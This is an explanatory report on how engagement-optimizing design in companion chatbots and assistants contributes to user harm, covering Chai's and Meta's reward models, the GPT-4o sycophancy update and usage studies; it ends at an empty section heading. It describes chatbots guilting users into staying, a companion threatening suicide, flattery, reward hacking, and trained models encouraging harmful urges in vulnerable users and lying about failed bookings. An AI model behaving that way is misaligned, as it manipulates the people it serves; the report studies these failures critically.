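# Engagement-optimizing design features as causes of companion chatbot incidents

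## Companion chatbots, incidents and design features

A companion chatbot is a conversational program that companies offer or people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) traces the idea to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and answering from a script. Today's companions run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue. They can hold unscripted conversations at any hour and keep a consistent character for months. Many users report comfort and some relief from loneliness. Others have become dependent on a chatbot or have come to serious harm, and families have blamed chatbots for several deaths, including that of Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old who used the app Character.AI.

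A companion chatbot's messages depend on how the product is designed, though accounts of these cases tend to focus on the messages themselves. Unlike an output, which is a single message, a design feature is a lasting property of the product that its maker could change, such as what the chatbot stores about a user or when the app sends a notification. Four features matter most here: romantic and relationship-seeking behaviour, memory that persists between conversations, messages that the chatbot sends first, and replies that make it hard to say goodbye.

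### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz are dedicated companion apps. Replika gives each user a single animated companion, which has a diary, a memory of earlier conversations and a room that the user can decorate. The other four let users choose from a great many characters, most of them made by other users, or create their own.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, audited Replika and four smaller apps and found that customisation sets such products apart. Users can choose a character's looks, gender, age, backstory and "thoughts". The apps add synthetic voices, generated pictures and sometimes video calls, and several have game-like levels, shops or daily tasks. Replika opens with a long questionnaire about the user's desires and mental health. Rauh and colleagues note that its diary and memory strengthen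 the illusion that the character goes on living while the app is closed.

Makers of general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer them for search, writing and code, without presenting them as companions. But these assistants reply in a conversational tone and can recall earlier exchanges. According to the Congressional Research Service, many of them do not steer away from emotional or intimate talk. People sometimes form relationships with these systems by accident, in the course of ordinary work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

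This makes the category hard to define. One bill in the US Congress, the CHAT Act, would cover software whose primary purpose is to simulate friendship, companionship or therapeutic talk. Another, the GUARD Act, defines the category by behaviour and would cover chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship, for instance through persistent responses that suggest affection. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count any AI system that gives a person companionship, whatever its designer intended. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companions that run on AI agents, distinguishes companions by their "relational purpose" and the configurations that serve it.

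How people use a chatbot is a better guide to the causes of incidents than the product's label, because a feature such as memory can affect a lonely person in ChatGPT as well as in Replika. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science went further in *AI Chatbots* (2026), concluding that policy gains nothing from separating companion chatbots from others that people happen to use for company. That is probably too strong. The same document cites a study of simulated adolescent mental health emergencies in which general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. This suggests that a product's label is related to how it behaves, even though it is a poor guide to who uses the product for company.

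### How many people use them

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support range from 4% to about a third, mostly because the survey questions differed. The low estimates come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, a table from the same survey, puts companionship at 4%.

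The British figure is much higher. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial of chatbots that varied in how much they sought a bond with the user. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had turned to general assistants and only 5% to AI made for companionship.

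*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) describes an Elon University survey that classed 27% of US adult internet users as companion users. The definition was very wide and included anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Of these companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. About 9% had used a chatbot for romantic chat, or roughly one in forty adult internet users.

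AI companion use is more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom said they had used AI as a companion. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 US teenagers that Rauh and colleagues cite, 72% had tried an AI companion at least once and 52% were regular users, though only 33% used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or practising conversation. In a survey that JCOTS quotes, 78% of British teenagers with a favourite "companion" named ChatGPT.

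Dedicated companion apps are a small share of all this but still a large business. Character.AI reported more than 20 million monthly users in 2025, and people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times by July of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Rauh and colleagues report 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy* (2026) reports 3,200 new releases in 2025 alone. The two counts must be based on different definitions of a companion app.

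### From feature to harm

The argument that a design feature can cause harm is that it shapes many of the chatbot's outputs, which in turn affect the user's state and behaviour. State includes mood and attachment, and behaviour includes how long they use the chatbot and whether they still see friends. These changes may then lead to harm, such as lost sleep, isolation, self-injury or death.

Engagement and emotional dependence both belong to the middle of that chain, and writers often conflate them. Engagement is use, measured by session length, message count and how often a person returns. Emotional dependence is a need for the chatbot's emotional support, with distress when the chatbot is absent. Someone can spend hours on an app for fun and drop it without regret. In a survey of 404 regular companion users reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, enjoyment and curiosity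 were the most common reasons for continuing. Dependence is also harder to measure, and researchers have used quite different proxies for it. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. In the Elon survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, but neither this answer nor the sadness rating amounts to a diagnosis.

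Knox and colleagues draw a longer causal chain. It begins with causes such as commercial incentives or training a system to maximise engagement, which lead to traits of the companion, which in turn lead to harms such as reduced autonomy or poorer human relationships. They present every link as a hypothesis to be tested. They define harm by comparing the user's life with what it would be without the companion, and with what it would be with a more responsibly designed one. By the second comparison, a companion that helps a lonely person can still harm them if a better design would have helped as much without, say, discouraging them from seeing friends.

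Each step from design feature to harm needs its own evidence, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps. JCOTS found little scientific support for general claims that features cause emotional harm across a population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. Researchers can turn a feature on for half of a group and measure attachment after a month, but they can't run that experiment with suicide as the outcome. For the gravest harms, evidence for the last step therefore comes mainly from individual cases, and the conclusions depend a good deal on how people write those cases up.

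In an invented example, a nineteen-year-old student has talked to the same character on a companion app every night since the autumn. Early on, she told it that her father left when she was eight. At 1:30 a.m. the night before an exam, she types that she has to sleep. The character replies that it will sit alone in the dark until she comes back, and that it had thought she, of all people, would not walk out on someone. She stays until four and misses the exam. Other nights go much the same way. By spring she has stopped seeing her friends, and when an outage takes the app offline for two days, she injures herself.

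The Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) takes its headline from an example in a working paper on how popular companion apps respond when users say goodbye.

An incident report might accurately state that a chatbot sent a manipulative message to a vulnerable user, who later harmed herself. That report would suggest fixing only the message, perhaps with a filter for similar sentences. Now suppose an investigator also obtains the product's settings and finds that the character's hidden instructions tell it to show sadness whenever a user leaves. A memory store had saved a remark about her father and fed it into the conversation that night. The company had tested a version without the sadness instruction and dropped it because sessions got shorter. The investigator can now name two design features, the sadness instruction and the memory function, that also affect every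 other user of the app. A filter might have caught that one message, but the same instruction would have produced another the next night.

The student's story is an incident, meaning one or more events in which someone came to harm and a chatbot plausibly played a part. Incident coding assigns standard categories to such reports so that researchers can count and compare them. A contributing factor is a condition that helped to produce the incident but was not sufficient alone. In her case, the contributing factors include the farewell rule, the memory function, her childhood, the late hour and the outage. A root cause is a contributing factor early enough in the chain that changing it would prevent similar incidents. Her childhood is early enough, but no one can change it. The farewell rule is a fair candidate, and so is the company's habit of judging versions by session length, which lies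 earlier still and would have shaped other features too. An incident can have more than one root cause, and how far back an investigator traces the causes is partly a matter of judgement.

### Malfunction and harm by design

In 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing generated messages declaring love for users and a wish to be human. The Congressional Research Service lists the episode alongside an invented journal citation as an example of chatbot error, which is a reasonable classification for a search tool. On Replika, a declaration of love would be intended behavior. The app's store description offers a "romantic partner", and about half of its users had a romantic relationship with the chatbot in 2022.

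When a chatbot breaks its intended character, the remedy is to restore the behaviour its maker wanted. That remedy doesn't help when a chatbot harms someone while behaving as designed. A tester who checks each product against its specification will catch Bing's declarations of love but pass Replika's, regardless of their effect on users.

A chatbot can cause harm "as designed" even if nobody intended or noticed the harm. For example, chatbots tend to agree with their users too readily because developers train them on human ratings, and people rate agreement highly. This tendency counts as a design feature because it is lasting and the maker could change it, even if nobody wrote a rule telling the chatbot to flatter. Definitions of the dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own interests or intentions, are similar. Rauh and colleagues adopt one that applies regardless of the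 designer's intent, and the one in Californian law, which a California Assembly bill analysis sets out, depends on an interface's "substantial effect" on the user's autonomy and choice.

Some incidents are hard to classify as either malfunctions or results of design. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and collected excerpts from most of their chats. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Probably nobody at the company wrote that threat, and the company could fairly call it a malfunction. But they also found milder outputs that could keep users attached, such as coaxing them to keep talking, claiming to need their care, and pushing the relationship forward. Chen and Hiniker conclude that the products "are designed to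 hold onto users tightly". The interviews and chat excerpts show this pattern in the outputs, but they cannot show which setting produced it or whether anyone chose it.

Harm can also arise without any objectionable message. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzes Reddit accounts relevant to teenage users, including accounts of people who were distressed because a companion's memory had changed or the service had become unavailable. It concludes that better replies from the model cannot remove such risks on their own, and that the memory, persona and permissions around the model also need attention.

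Two questions remain. Which design features have experiments shown to increase dependence, rather than just time spent or passing enjoyment? And how could someone reporting an incident name such a feature as a cause when they usually have only the message and the harm?

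## How companion products are tuned for engagement

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and each rewards a different kind of use. Advertising ties revenue to use most directly. HiWaifu, one of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, plays a full-screen video every time a user opens a chat, so someone who opens ten chats a day is probably worth more to the company than someone who opens two. Subscribers pay the same fee however long they talk, so the company needs them to renew, which may depend more on attachment to a character than on hours spent. In-app purchases also draw on attachment, because users can spend the app's own currency on items for their character. Linky, another of the audited apps, earned about $700,000 from in-app purchases in one month, according to Sensor Tower figures in Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual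 nightmare*.

Long conversations also cost money, since the company pays for computing every time the chatbot replies. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) describes this as a financial pressure on companion apps in general. Character.AI's users averaged 75 minutes a day on the platform, yet its annualised revenue was only a little over $30 million, according to 刘's *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That comes to roughly $1.50 a year for each monthly user. Character.AI did not push subscriptions and advertising hard until 2025, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. By then it had made its product worse in pursuit of revenue and was still burning cash, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

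Heavy use therefore doesn't guarantee profit, but companies have other reasons to want it. When investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in March 2023, the company announced that users had sent its characters a billion messages in the previous month, and 刘 says this growth attracted the capital. Companies can also sell heavy users' attention to advertisers later. *Character.AI optimizes ad monetization across 1+ hour of daily user engagement*, a case study by the advertising vendor Liftoff, calls the app's scale and "deep engagement" a significant opportunity.

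### Three routes into a product

A behaviour that keeps people talking can enter a product because someone wrote it in, because tests or training selected it, or because the model learned it from text.

Part of a companion chatbot's behaviour comes from text and code that a person can read. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. A character card gives a character's name, traits and manner, and on many apps users write these cards themselves. Program code controls when the app sends a notification or gives a reward. Models have also got better at following written instructions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% across the pre-launch and early versions of Meta's character chatbot. A card that describes a jealous girlfriend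 presumably now produces jealous replies more consistently.

A company can tune a companion product by selection, without describing the behaviour it wants. In an A/B test, it gives two versions of the product to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one that performs better on a chosen measure. It can also train a reward model, a second model that predicts how users or paid raters will respond to a reply, and use the predictions to choose replies or train the chatbot. In both cases, the company specifies a result, such as more messages. The process then favours whatever behaviour produces that result, and staff may never notice what the behaviour is.

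Inherited behaviour comes from the model's training text. Characters in romance novels and role-play plead, pine and get jealous, and a model that imitates such text can do the same without being told to. It can also pick up habits from the conversation. Nie and colleagues stripped emojis from the replies before their reward model scored them, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages. This is good evidence that models inherit surface habits. They could plausibly inherit clinginess from fiction in the same way, but nobody has isolated that effect as cleanly.

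### Chai's pipeline in 2023

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research tuned the chatbots on its companion app. This is the easiest documented pipeline to follow, although its model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, is long obsolete. The paper reports the reward signal, the selection method and the results on real users, which companion companies rarely publish together.

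Chai first fine-tuned the model, which means it continued training it on a narrower set of texts. It chose novels and other literature because standard conversation data had produced bland replies. This is an example of the inherited route, except that the developers chose the source text deliberately. The choice of text affected conversation length. Before any reward model was added, conversations with a version of GPT-J that others had fine-tuned differently were about 16% longer than those with Chai's own version.

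Chai labelled chatbot replies as engaging or unengaging based on what users did after receiving them, so nobody had to read the conversations or judge whether they were good for the user. Its dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, with a record of what the user did next. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging (*y* = 1) if the user sent another message and unengaging (*y* = 0) if they didn't. A stricter version required two further messages. Another scheme gave a zero to any reply that the user had asked the app to regenerate, and a third used star ratings.

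The company then trained a small reward model on these labels to estimate

*R*(reply) = P(*y* = 1 | reply, conversation so far),

the probability that a given reply would count as engaging. When a user wrote something, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Machine-learning engineers call this best-of-*N* selection, here with *N* = 4. It leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. Sixteen candidates lengthened conversations by a further 13.6% compared with four, but they also cost more computing and risked slower replies, and an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%. Chai stayed with four.

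The last step was a live test. In one experiment, the company assigned each group of new users one of three reward models, or none, and followed them for thirty days. Conversation length here means the average number of user messages per session, and retention the share of users still active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
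|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would have come back anyway, a 30% gain means 13. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over the no-retry label may not be real. The reward model that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, so a company tuning for "engagement" gets a different chatbot depending on which measure it picks. In the paper's other tests, which used more training data, conversations grew by up to 70%. The published text still has an "X" in several places where a number should be, so its smaller comparisons deserve some caution.

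The continuation label also favors replies that delay a goodbye, whether or not anyone at the company intended this. If a user says good night and the chatbot says it back, the conversation ends and the reply gets a zero. A reply that asks another question gets a one if the user answers. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries and retention but not farewells, so it's unclear whether their chatbot became harder to leave.

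### Meta's later systems

Meta has since used a much larger version of this approach for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues state that the goal was to improve engagement "breadth and depth". Breadth is roughly the share of days on which a user engages, and depth is the amount of engagement among people who engage at all. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta trained a reward model on their choices, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scored higher. The team developed 15 versions. Of the eight it released after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

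In the eighth, version 12, selection went wrong even by the company's own measure. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually large margin. But the breadth of real engagement barely changed and its depth fell 2.9%, while emoji use rose sharply. Training had raised the reward model's scores without making the replies more engaging to users. Engineers call this reward hacking, and Meta's team responded by treating any win rate above 65% as a warning.

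The team also chose not to use signals such as thumbs-up directly in reinforcement learning, because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. It used predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation only to help choose training examples. Meta therefore knew about some distortions in these signals and limited them, but it judged success in the A/B tests by a week of engagement, which is too short to tell whether anyone was becoming dependent.

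A separate Meta experiment did train on user reactions directly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model that predicted whether a reply from the Meta AI assistant would receive a heart emoji. They then trained versions of the assistant with different weights on that prediction, alongside helpfulness and safety. Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand. The version with the most weight on hearts raised that rate by 28%, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its tone also became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell.

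The assistant also began to say goodbye at odd moments. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye turn after turn. Users had tended to give hearts to warm closing messages, so training favoured closing messages. Chai's continuation label would have discouraged them, since it gives a zero to the last reply in every conversation. The choice of training signal can thus affect how a chatbot handles goodbyes, even if that choice was made for unrelated reasons.

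### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind happened in a general assistant, ChatGPT. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

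The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also reported that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

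OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The new model did well on automated evaluations, but none of those the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. In the A/B test, people who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched. Within three days it had changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and it then restored the previous model.

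This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't include the underlying data or how much each change contributed. Still, it is unusually specific, and parts of it are against the company's interest. The ratings helped to select a behaviour that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged.

### Training that finds vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training chatbots on user feedback could produce behavior worse than flattery. They had language models play the users and repeatedly trained chatbots to earn more positive feedback from them. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot about urges such as drug use or violence and rewarded it for encouraging those urges. The chatbot started as a safety-trained model that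 almost never did this, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the urges, sometimes with practical advice.

Most real people wouldn't reward such replies, so the team then made only a small fraction of the users "gameable" by describing them in their background details as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, training produced a chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour in them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The difference would hardly show in an average across all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly detected it either.

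Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in a travel-booking setting it replaced one form of deception with another. Instead of lying that a failed booking had gone through, the chatbot talked the user out of the trip.

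The experiment shows that manipulation can emerge without anyone asking for it. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in real products, because the users were simulations built to be exploitable, the conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the models were small ones from 2024. Commercial systems also combine user feedback with other signals, as Meta and OpenAI did. For companion apps, the 2% result is the most worrying, because the people most likely to reward a clingy or indulgent chatbot may be the ones it harms most.

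### How common the features are

Rauh and colleagues provide the most detailed count for dedicated companion apps. They listed more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those built around simulated, customisable relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 a researcher followed a script on each app, covering sign-up, free use and paid use, and checked what notifications arrived after 4 and 25 hours away. Two team members independently annotated the recordings of free and paid use. They recorded 575 observations, including 276 dark patterns and 171 cases of anthropomorphism, where the app presented its character as a human being with feelings, a past or a physical life.

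Most of the dark patterns had more to do with money than with conversation. In 87 cases the app hid, delayed or distorted information, for example by claiming that a character had "infinite" memory. Another 100 involved the way the app presented choices, often a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The remaining 89 fitted neither group. The total is therefore a poor measure of how hard an app works to keep people talking. The engagement features that the audit describes are more informative:

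| Feature | Apps that had it |
|---|---|
| Prompts to return regularly, such as daily rewards or concern after an absence | All five |
| In-app currency | All five |
| Currency for opening the app each day | Replika, Linky, Paradot |
| Levels that track the "relationship" with a character | Replika, Linky, Paradot |
| Public usage figures and ratings for characters | Linky, HiWaifu, Paradot |
| Currency for turning on notifications | Linky, Paradot |
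| Card-drawing games of chance | Linky |

The five apps are not a random sample, and the researchers saw each one only as a new user would. The audit did not measure how people responded to these features. The annotators disagreed about 6% of observations on average and 12% of those in the open-ended group, often over when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. The concept itself makes that line hard to draw, and better training for annotators probably would not solve the problem.

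*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 general-purpose models with 660 prompts written to draw out six kinds of dark pattern. One category, "user retention", covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is. Models did this in 77% of responses to the relevant prompts, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

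The prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, so 77% is not a rate for ordinary conversations. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the team tested them without the private system prompts that companies use in their products. Despite the category's name, the benchmark didn't measure whether anyone stayed longer or came back. Models differed widely on the same prompts, however, which suggests that the technology does not inevitably produce a high rate.

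### What would show intent

Kran and colleagues go further and conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. Their method can't support that, because they recorded only what the models wrote, and a model might praise its maker because of an instruction, a reward signal or the text it learned from. Similarly, finding that a behaviour raises engagement doesn't show that a company built it for that purpose. Chai's continuation label could have unintentionally made its chatbot harder to leave, and Meta's surge in emojis was a side effect that its team then worked to reverse.

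Some features are clearly deliberate. A daily reward scheme doesn't come from a model's training data. A person designed it, plainly to bring users back. Behaviours in the chatbot's messages are harder to judge, because it matters exactly what the company is said to have intended. Meta's engineers said they intended to raise engagement, but that doesn't mean they intended each behaviour that raised it. OpenAI didn't intend the flattery, but it chose the reward signal and decided to launch after testers had raised doubts. A company that notices a harmful behaviour and keeps it because engagement numbers are good has made a choice about that behaviour, wherever it came from.

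Evidence of intent therefore has to come mostly from inside the company. The strongest would be a system prompt or notification rule that calls for the behaviour, with a record of who wrote it and why. Instructions for annotators to prefer replies that express longing would be nearly as good. If the behaviour was selected, the useful records are the definition of the reward, the results of tests with and without the behaviour, and the reasons staff gave for the version they released. Complaints help to establish when the company knew. Some documents of this kind have come out in lawsuits. Outsiders can compare apps. If one product works without a behaviour that another shows constantly, the behaviour is probably avoidable, but this doesn't show that anyone chose it.

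To prevent the next incident, an investigator needs to know how the behaviour got into the product, even when intent cannot be proved. In the invented case of the student who missed her exam, deleting the sadness instruction would be a sensible first fix. If a reward model had selected the same behaviour, the character's instructions might have contained nothing suspicious. The investigator would have had to ask how the company labelled its training data, and the company would have had to change the labels and retrain the model.

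## What studies of emotional chatbot use found about dependence

A company's tests can show that a feature keeps people talking, but not whether they come to depend on the chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of that question. One examined how people were already using ChatGPT. The other gave ChatGPT to volunteers for four weeks and tracked their loneliness and dependence.

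### Emotional use on ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked mainly at Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with the model in real time. They expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing. They defined "power users" as people who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day of the study, and compared them with a random sample of voice users.

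The team analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, using 25 automated classifiers. Each classifier prompted a language model with a specific question, such as whether the chatbot had called the user "honey" or another pet name. Five broad classifiers first checked the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence or concerns about self-worth. If one of them found such signs, the related narrower classifiers also ran. Twelve of the narrower classifiers covered the user's messages, six covered the chatbot's, and two covered exchanges between them.

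The classifiers are rough instruments. Phang and colleagues checked each one against only a small set of examples, and the classifiers detect wording rather than states of mind. Someone who writes "I couldn't have got through this week without you" may be dependent or just grateful. The team treats the results as descriptive statistics, which seems right.

Emotional use was highly concentrated. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most people rarely or never set off most of the classifiers for emotional use, often doing so in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The classifiers fired regularly for the top tenth of users, though not necessarily the same people for every classifier, and for a few people they fired in more than half of their conversations. These were some of the heaviest voice users on the service, and even among them frequent emotional use was unusual. An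 average across all users would hide it, much as the average in Williams and colleagues' simulation hid the few users whom the chatbot manipulated.

A pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. Among the roughly 400 respondents who held most of their conversations in English, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often, so the classifiers seem to detect something real. The survey probably missed many of the people of most interest, because it was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while voice mode had started out on phones.

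The team also tracked power users over time. Emotional content stayed flat or declined for most of them but rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in people's lives caused the rise. They compared users who had written custom instructions for ChatGPT with those who hadn't, and found no meaningful difference in how often the classifiers fired. This comparison is the closest the platform study comes to testing a product setting, but users chose the setting themselves.

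### The four-week trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the linked trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They gave volunteers accounts with GPT-4o and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished, and together they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbot modes and one of three conversation types, which made nine groups of about 109 people each. In text mode, people typed to ordinary ChatGPT. In neutral voice mode, a system prompt made the chatbot professional and emotionally distant, while in engaging voice mode another prompt made it more responsive and expressive. Some people received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others received an impersonal one, such as how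 historical events shaped modern technology. The rest talked about whatever they liked.

Four questionnaires supplied the outcomes:

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1 to 4 | Start of the trial |
| Socialising with real people | LSNS-6 | 0 to 5 | Start of the trial |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | ADS-9 | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
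| Problematic use of the chatbot | PCUS | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

The dependence questionnaire covers need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of life. The study first measured both after a week of chatting, presumably because people cannot report needing a chatbot they have not yet used. The baseline therefore already included any effect from that first week.

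The average dependence score at that point was 1.45, close to the minimum of 1, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial therefore provides much better evidence about brief daily use by people with little attachment to a chatbot than about people who already spend their evenings with one.

### The March and October versions

Fang and colleagues posted their first results in March 2025 and a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, in October. Both versions cover the same 981 people, but their conclusions differ on whether the assigned conditions had an effect.

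| Comparison | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against text | Less loneliness and dependence with voice, fading at high use | No significant effect |
| Personal against open-ended talk | Slightly more loneliness, less dependence | No significant effect |
| Heavier against lighter users | Heavier users worse on all four outcomes | Heavier users consistently worse |

A statistical choice in the March analysis may explain the disagreement. Its main regressions adjusted for how many minutes a day each person spent with the chatbot, but the assigned mode had changed those minutes. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for something that the treatment has changed can make an effect appear where there is none.

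Suppose, for illustration, that

minutes = 4 + 2*V* + *K*,

where *V* is 1 for voice and 0 for text, and *K* is a person's own pull towards the chatbot. Suppose also that only this pull matters for dependence:

dependence = 1.5 + 0.1*K*.

Neither voice nor time spent has any effect on dependence here. But *K* equals minutes − 4 − 2*V*, and substituting that gives

dependence = 1.1 + 0.1 × minutes − 0.2*V*.

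A regression on minutes and mode would recover exactly this line. Voice would look protective and every extra minute would look harmful, even though neither has any effect. The regression compares people who spent the same number of minutes with the chatbot. Because typing produced shorter sessions, the people who typed for ten minutes a day were more drawn to the chatbot than those who talked for ten minutes.

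The March results have this pattern, with voice apparently protective and longer use apparently harmful. That doesn't prove that the adjustment produced the results, and Fang and colleagues may have had other reasons for the revision. But anyone who still cites the trial as evidence that voice or personal conversation protects against dependence is relying on a finding that the researchers no longer report.

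The revised result is also weak evidence that an expressive personality is harmless. The modes were less distinct than their names suggest. When Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on the trial's conversations, ordinary text ChatGPT showed more emotional cues than even the engaging voice. People in the voice groups could also type, because the platform couldn't prevent it. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one had any effect. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues note that the holidays or the time of year could explain this.

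### Why heavy use cannot settle the question

Both versions found that people who used the chatbot more fared worse. In the March analysis, longer daily use was associated with more loneliness, less socialising, more problematic use and, most strongly, more emotional dependence. Among the heaviest users, dependence rose and socialising fell during the trial.

But the researchers assigned only a minimum of five minutes a day, and participants chose whether to stay longer. The extra time may have made people dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have stayed longer. Something else, such as a breakup or a lost job, may also have given them both more free time and more need for company. In the invented case of the student who missed her exam, her hours on the app rose while her friendships fell away. A survey in April would have recorded her heavy use and her isolation, but it could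 not have shown which led to the other.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's scores at the start, which removes part of this problem. The adjustment would largely account for lonely people who used the chatbot more and stayed lonely, but not for a person whose life got worse in the second week or for traits the questionnaires didn't measure.

Random assignment allows a rough check of whether time with a chatbot is harmful in itself. People given the engaging voice instead of text spent about 1.8 more minutes a day with the chatbot. If that extra time were harmful, they should have ended up a little more dependent, but the revised analysis detected no such difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that time alone causes harm, since 1.8 minutes is a small increase and the voice could have had some benefit that cancelled out the harm.

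Among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most, however, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic, which is also the condition most like a companion app. A feature may have little effect on the average user but still draw a few people into very long use. With nine groups, though, only about eleven people from each would be in the top tenth by chance, so this is at best something to test in a larger trial.

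### Companion apps against other activities

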